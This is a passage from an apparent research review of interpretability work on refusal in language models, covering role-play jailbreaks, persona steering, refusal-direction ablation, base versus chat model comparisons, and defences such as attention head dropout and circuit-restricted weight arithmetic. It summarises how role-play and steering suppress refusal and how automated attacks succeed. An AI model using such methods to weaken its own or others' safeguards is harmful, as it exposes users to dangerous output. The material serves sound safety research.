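Here $\hat{v}$ is the unit vector pointing towards the assistant. If the minimum is 5, capping adds 2 to a component of 3 and leaves a component of 6 unchanged. Capping several layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four capability tests. The researchers chose the best settings on those same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

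One conversation with Qwen links the axis to refusal more directly. The model began by playing a criminal and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. With capping, it still played the role but refused or redirected the harmful questions.

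### What happens to the refusal signal in role-play

Role-play could reduce refusal by making a request look harmless to the model, by weakening the model's refusal signal, or by preventing the model from acting on that signal. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined these possibilities in four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and presented each request with and without role-play. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models refused 41.0–99.4% of harmful requests without role-play and 0–10.4% with it.

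The researchers computed the difference-in-means between harmful and harmless requests without role-play, $r$, and with it, $\delta$. They then measured how much of the original difference remained:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means role-play left the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remained along that direction. In late layers, for requests the models no longer refused, $\rho$ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the reply. For requests the models still refused, $\rho$ was 0.26 to 0.30 at the tokens that introduce the reply.

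Like Zhao and colleagues' results on harm and refusal, these figures suggest that the model can represent a request as harmful but fail to refuse it. They fit less well with the idea that the persona blocks a strong refusal signal after it reaches the late layers, because the signal was already weak where the reply begins. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering models towards compliance moved harmful requests closer to harmless ones inside the network, so steering may also affect how a model represents harm. The evidence for this is a two-dimensional plot of the activations, which can distort distances.

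The role-play comparison has a confound because most of the models received a system message only in the condition without role-play. The pattern was the same in Gemma, which had no system message in either condition.

Adding the character description to a prompt that already contained the scenario and instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 12.4 percentage points, much less than adding either of the other two parts did. A successful role-play attack is therefore weak evidence that a change of character caused the model to stop refusing.

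Chowdhury and colleagues also tested heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the outputs of three heads in one layer with their outputs on a prompt without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points. Doing the same to random heads in that layer did not reproduce the effect. The prompts did not describe a character, so the three heads respond to the scenario or its wording. These heads are in the layer right after the style modulation heads.

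### A trait of the character or a separate signal

Refusal may be one trait of the assistant character, like its courtesy. A model that moves away from the character would then lose some of its tendency to refuse along with its usual manner. Alternatively, the model may use the request to compute a separate refusal signal, which the character can strengthen or override.

If refusal is a trait of the character the model is playing, many of the same heads should contribute to persona and refusal, and removing style heads should change both. If refusal depends on a separate signal, the two sets of heads could be mostly different, and researchers should be able to restore refusal without ending the role-play.

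Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis have a cosine similarity of only −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. This result is compatible with both accounts, although the first might seem to predict that the two directions are close. The refusal direction is calculated from harmful and harmless requests to the same assistant. If $c$ represents the character and $r$ the response to harm, the average activations are $c + r$ and $c$, and their difference is $r$. The subtraction removes whatever the character contributes equally to both, even if the model needs it in order to refuse.

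A stronger test is whether more responsible characters refuse more. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used either system messages or steering to give models personas based on five standard personality traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, a conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when set by a system message, with an attack success rate of 3.8%. Steering the model to the same persona at a similar strength gave a rate of 81.8%. In this model, the vector for conscientiousness pointed away from the refusal direction more than any other trait's vector did. A vector can therefore make a character sound responsible while weakening refusal, which is easier to explain if refusal is a separate signal. Steering had much smaller effects in Gemma 3 27B and two Qwen3.5 models, so this conflict does not occur in every model.

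*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that the same steering led a model to comply with 95% of harmful requests when it had an evil persona, but with 45% when it was the default assistant. The study concludes that the change in safety follows from a change in persona. However, the assistant's answers to other questions showed no sign of evil at any steering strength, so the model could comply with harmful requests without taking on an evil persona.

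A model playing a character may also keep part of its default assistant persona. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 3 4B that made replies more like the default assistant's. In the middle and later layers studied, these features were active during role-play, though less than in ordinary replies, and inactive when the model wrote about characters in a story. The study found only a few such features and did not test refusal.

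The evidence favours a separate refusal signal that persona and context can weaken. The model often still represents harm when it stops refusing, and in the capped conversation it refused or redirected harmful questions while staying in its role. The evidence that this weakening happens mainly in late layers is less convincing.

Nobody seems to have compared refusal heads and style heads in the same model. The closest comparison is in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), which found that heads associated with hallucination overlapped with refusal heads. Patching 20 of the shared heads raised the attack success rate. Hallucination is one of the six personas that Izawa and colleagues studied, but *The Unintended Trade-off* studied truthfulness in general, so its heads may not be the ones that produce a requested persona.

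The published locations suggest that the strongest style heads and the strongest refusal heads are different. The style modulation heads are 44% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B and 71% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. The heads that contributed most to Son and colleagues' shared refusal direction were in the last fifth of the layers in fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. But that study's scoring method tends to give later heads higher scores, and earlier heads could still affect both behaviours. A direct test would remove the style heads and measure refusal of harmful requests, then remove the refusal heads and measure how well the model keeps a harmless persona.

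## What safety training does to heads, and training that uses the findings

Safety training might create the heads that make a chat model refuse, or it might use heads that pretraining already produced. To find out which, researchers have compared chat models with their base models, the same networks before post-training. Others have tried new forms of safety training, either to spread refusal over more heads or to change only the weights that affect it.

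### Base-model attention in a chat model

Zhou and colleagues, who developed the Ships score for finding safety heads, replaced all the attention weights of an aligned chat model with those of its base model, leaving the MLPs and all other weights unchanged. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the chat model, so they concluded that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pretraining.

This makes sense if the heads of a base model already carry information about a request to the end of the prompt. The model needs that information to predict text, even if it is never trained to refuse. Post-training could then teach the MLPs to make a refusal more likely when that information includes signs of harm. In Qwen3 4B, fine-tuning on mathematics weakened the refusal signal but hardly changed where the heads attended, which fits this account.

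However, the experiment covers only one of two possible hybrids. The other would combine the chat model's attention with the base model's remaining weights. The table shows how each hybrid should respond to harmful requests, depending on which post-training changes produce refusal.

| Changes that produce refusal | Base attention, chat-model MLPs | Chat-model attention, base MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP changes alone | Refuses | Answers |
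| Attention changes alone | Answers | Refuses |
| Either is enough | Refuses | Refuses |
| Both are needed | Answers | Answers |

The hybrid that kept refusing doesn't show whether refusal comes from the MLP changes alone or whether changes to either the MLPs or the heads are enough. If either is enough, post-training did build refusal into the heads, but the MLPs can produce refusals without it. Only the second hybrid could distinguish these cases.

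Zhou and colleagues also compared the ten highest-scoring safety heads in Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, which share a base model. The two lists overlapped considerably, whether the researchers made attention uniform or scaled down the heads' outputs. Two random lists of ten from 1,024 heads would share only 0.1 heads on average, so chance can't explain the overlap. But Ships can also select heads that merely disturb later layers, and both models could have inherited such heads from their base model. Ranking the heads on harmless requests as well would show whether the shared ones matter specifically for refusal.

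### The refusal direction before and after post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's chat model, and a version with only supervised fine-tuning. Different teams trained the last two from the same base, so the fine-tuned version is not an earlier stage of the chat model.

The researchers used Arditi and colleagues' method to find a refusal direction in each version, then tested some of the directions in other versions too. The table gives the share of replies that opened with a refusal phrase.

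| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused, direction removed (%) | Harmless requests refused, direction added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21 | 1 |
| Base | Base | 17 | 59 |
| Fine-tuned | No intervention | 99 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 79 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 99 | 85 |
| Chat | No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Chat | Chat | 1 | 100 |
| Chat | Fine-tuned | 36 | 98 |
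| Chat | Base | 95 | 8 |

The base model's direction had almost no effect in the chat model and a low cosine similarity with the directions from the other two versions. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The evidence from the fine-tuned version is more mixed, because adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing the base direction from this version had no effect, but removing its own direction had little effect either.

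The base model also refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may mostly represent harm, while the chat model's direction represents refusal. The comparison would then be partly between two different signals, like those Zhao and colleagues found at different tokens.

The fine-tuned version's refusal direction worked well in the chat model, although the two models were trained separately. This resembles the overlap between safety heads in Llama 2 and Vicuna, and suggests that a shared base model influences where refusal develops in the model. Du and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Connor Kissane and colleagues that a chat model's refusal direction works in its base model. So a base model can already turn this signal into a refusal, even if it seldom produces the signal itself.

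Post-training changed refusal more than it changed some other features. The base model's direction for truthfulness controlled true-or-false answers in the post-trained versions about as well as those versions' own directions did. The network also stored facts in nearly the same places before and after post-training.

These findings are compatible with the attention swap. The old heads could gather information about harm while the retrained MLPs write the result along a new direction. Computing the refusal direction in the hybrid model would test this, but no one seems to have done so.

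The order of training matters too. Son and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on knowledge and safety refusals because differences inside released chat models might only reflect how developers trained them. Training on knowledge refusals first preserved the models' general ability, while training on safety refusals first led to many safety refusals but substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers. The researchers therefore trained on knowledge refusals first, so they found the shared refusal heads in fine-tuned models trained in only that order.

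Developers can also start safety training earlier. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a method that includes regular reflections on safety in pretraining. The method reduced the base model's attack success rate on a set of harmful text completions from 9.89% to 2.92%, and a variant reduced it to 1.01%, before any supervised fine-tuning. If such methods become common, comparing base and chat models will reveal less about where refusal comes from.

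### Dropping heads during safety training

Huang and colleagues, who removed refusal by switching off dozens of heads, also added up the refusal scores of the eight most important heads for each request. The totals were much lower when the request came with an attack, and different attacks weakened different heads. The researchers reasoned that refusal would be harder to attack if it were spread over more heads.

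Their method, attention head dropout, switches off heads at random during safety training. At each training step, every head in every layer has its output $a^{l,h}$ replaced by

$$\tilde{a}^{l,h} = \frac{b^{l,h}}{1-\beta}\, a^{l,h}$$

Here $b^{l,h}$ is 0 with probability $\beta$ and 1 otherwise. On harmful requests $\beta$ is 0.5, so the model loses about half its heads at each step. Doubling the remaining outputs keeps the average total the same. If one head supplied the whole refusal signal, it would be missing half the time, and training would penalise the model for failing to refuse. If four heads could each cause a refusal, all four would be missing in only one step out of 16.

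The training data consist of 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones from Alpaca, each paired with the model's own original reply. Heads are dropped only on the harmful examples. The combined loss is

$$L = 0.2\, L_{\text{harmful}}(\beta = 0.5) + 0.8\, L_{\text{harmless}}(\beta = 0)$$

Both terms measure how improbable the original replies are under the model. The second discourages changes in how the model answers ordinary requests. The researchers report that dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.3 could lead to overfitting and make the model noticeably less useful.

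The next table gives the percentage of harmful replies under four automated attacks, before and after training.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-GA | 38 → 0.7 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.7 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 71 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 21 |
| SI-GCG | 80 → 0 | 74 → 0 | 81 → 0 | 75 → 8 |
| Adaptive | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 4 |

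The method reduced usefulness only slightly. MMLU scores fell by about one percentage point in three models and rose slightly in Qwen2. The largest fall on any of seven benchmarks was 2.5 points, for Llama 2 on science questions. Over-refusal hardly changed on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. It fell slightly in three models and rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama 2, so the method did not fix Llama 2's existing tendency to refuse these requests.

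After training, the models were also much less likely to give harmful replies when the researchers switched off the models' top-ranked heads. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that more heads now contribute to safety. But the training directly rewards refusing with heads switched off, and a model could learn to do this in other ways, such as relying more on its MLPs or producing a stronger refusal signal in the same heads.

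The experiments compared the trained models only with the originals, so the results don't separate the effect of dropout from that of the extra fine-tuning. Dropout probably matters, because the models wrote the training replies themselves and have little to learn from them when all the heads are working. Fine-tuning on the same examples without dropout would separate the two effects.

### Changing only the weights in a circuit

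In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to make models refuse chosen categories of request by changing a small part of the network. They tested six Llama and Gemma models on five categories: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. The last three include requests that many assistants would answer, such as a health prompt for "three words on feeling unwell today".

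The researchers first searched for a circuit using EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier. For each unwanted request, they ran the model once with the opening of a refusal added and once with the opening of a compliant reply. They then estimated how much each MLP output channel contributed to the difference in next-token predictions. A channel is one entry of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. They kept the top 15 or 20% of channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights.

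Next, they trained two copies of the model on the unwanted requests, one to refuse and one to comply, and let only the weights in the circuit change. They added the difference between the copies to the original weights:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{refuse}} - \theta_{\text{comply}})$$

Subtracting one copy from the other cancels changes common to both, such as those caused by seeing the same requests. The strength $\alpha$ can vary by model and category. The result is an ordinary model that needs no steering while it runs. The researchers plan to restrict access to the circuits and weight differences because others could use them to weaken refusal.

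In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the circuit was in layers 1 to 6 and the last layer, with little in between. Most other studies found refusal signals in the middle of the network, but this search differs in that both runs already contain the start of a reply. It may therefore find channels that detect a refusal in progress and help continue it, but miss those that start one. Early layers could detect the words of the opening, and the last layer could help choose the next word. The search also excluded attention heads, so it can't show whether they belong to the circuit.

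After the change, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.6% of crime requests, up from 42.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. The change worked less well for health requests. The model refused 51.4% of them, up from 12.2%, but also refused 10.8% of harmless requests. The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, so these figures may understate how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

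General ability changed little. Across the five categories, MMLU scores in Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 62.3 to 64.1, compared with 63.1 originally, and GSM8K scores ranged from 83.2 to 84.3, compared with 84.4. In Gemma 3 4B, GSM8K scores fell by at most 2.5 points. Instruction following declined more in one case, when training Llama to refuse sexual content lowered its IFEval score from 73.9 to 65.4.

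The changes also affected categories the researchers had not targeted. Llama's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, rose from 75.0% to 95.2% after the change for crime alone. Its refusal rate on a group of requests centred on sexual content rose from 67.5% to 97.5%. This may be welcome in a general safety measure, but it makes the method less useful for refusing one category at a time. On average, any two of Llama's five circuits shared about 73% of their channels, whereas two random sets of the same size would share 20%.

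### Does localising first beat training everything?

In the researchers' own comparisons, finding a circuit first sometimes helps but doesn't consistently beat training more of the network. Kasliwal and colleagues tested the same weight arithmetic on the lowest-ranked channels, on all the MLP outputs, and on the attention and MLP weights of every layer. The table shows the percentage of unwanted requests that Gemma 3 4B refused in each case, with the percentage of harmless requests refused in brackets.

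| Weights changed | Crime | Hate | Health | Legal | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 (0.4) | 64.6 (0.4) | 4.6 (0.4) | 1.0 (0.4) | 8.0 (0.4) |
| Circuit | 90.8 (2.8) | 91.0 (1.2) | 52.2 (9.6) | 36.8 (11.2) | 74.2 (3.2) |
| Lowest-ranked channels | 79.8 (2.8) | 87.0 (0.6) | 62.6 (26.4) | 27.2 (8.2) | 70.6 (3.2) |
| All MLP outputs | 83.0 (3.0) | 85.0 (1.0) | 52.4 (12.4) | 34.0 (6.4) | 75.0 (3.4) |
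| Attention and MLPs in every layer, strength 1.0 | 83.6 (2.2) | 86.4 (1.0) | 47.2 (4.2) | 23.8 (3.2) | 83.0 (3.6) |

The circuit did best on crime and hate, but changing every layer did better on sexual content and led the model to refuse fewer harmless health and legal requests. The researchers' main comparison makes changing every layer look much worse because it uses a strength of 1.5, at which the model refused 40.2% of harmless requests in the health test.

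Even the lowest-ranked channels produced most of the effect in Gemma. The choice of channels mattered more in Llama 3.1 8B, where the circuit led to an average of 20 percentage points more refusals of unwanted requests than the lowest-ranked channels did. But the lowest-ranked channels also caused fewer refusals of harmless requests in four of the five Llama categories, so using them at a higher strength might have narrowed the gap.

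The best evidence for the circuit comes from crime requests in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing all the MLP outputs made the model refuse 86.0% of those requests but also 15.4% of harmless ones, compared with 83.6% and 2.6% for the circuit. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit did worse on both measures for hate and health requests.

These methods also differed in how they were trained and how their strength was chosen. The researchers trained all the MLP outputs with LoRA for 25 passes through the data, but trained the circuit's weights directly for eight. They chose the circuit's strength under a limit on refusals of harmless requests, but chose the MLP baseline's strength to match the circuit's refusal rate on unwanted requests. Either difference could favour the circuit. All the results come from a single random seed.

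Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals alone did far worse. It made Gemma 3 4B refuse over 99% of unwanted requests in every category, but also between 18.6% and 90.8% of harmless ones. Developers would normally include harmless requests with helpful answers, but this training had none, so it poorly represents training the whole model.

Head dropout can't show whether identifying particular heads improves training, because it doesn't target any. Huang and colleagues applied it to every layer to avoid fitting the method to one model's arrangement of safety heads. Pinpoint tuning for sycophancy did target particular heads, but tuning random heads gave most of the same gain. The study that chose training examples by the refusal cliff reported no comparison with randomly chosen examples.

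Localisation might still protect a model's other abilities better than wider training, though results for pinpoint tuning were mixed. Kasliwal and colleagues, who developed the circuit method, report MMLU and GSM8K scores only for the original models and those with changed circuits, so we cannot yet compare the method with wider training.
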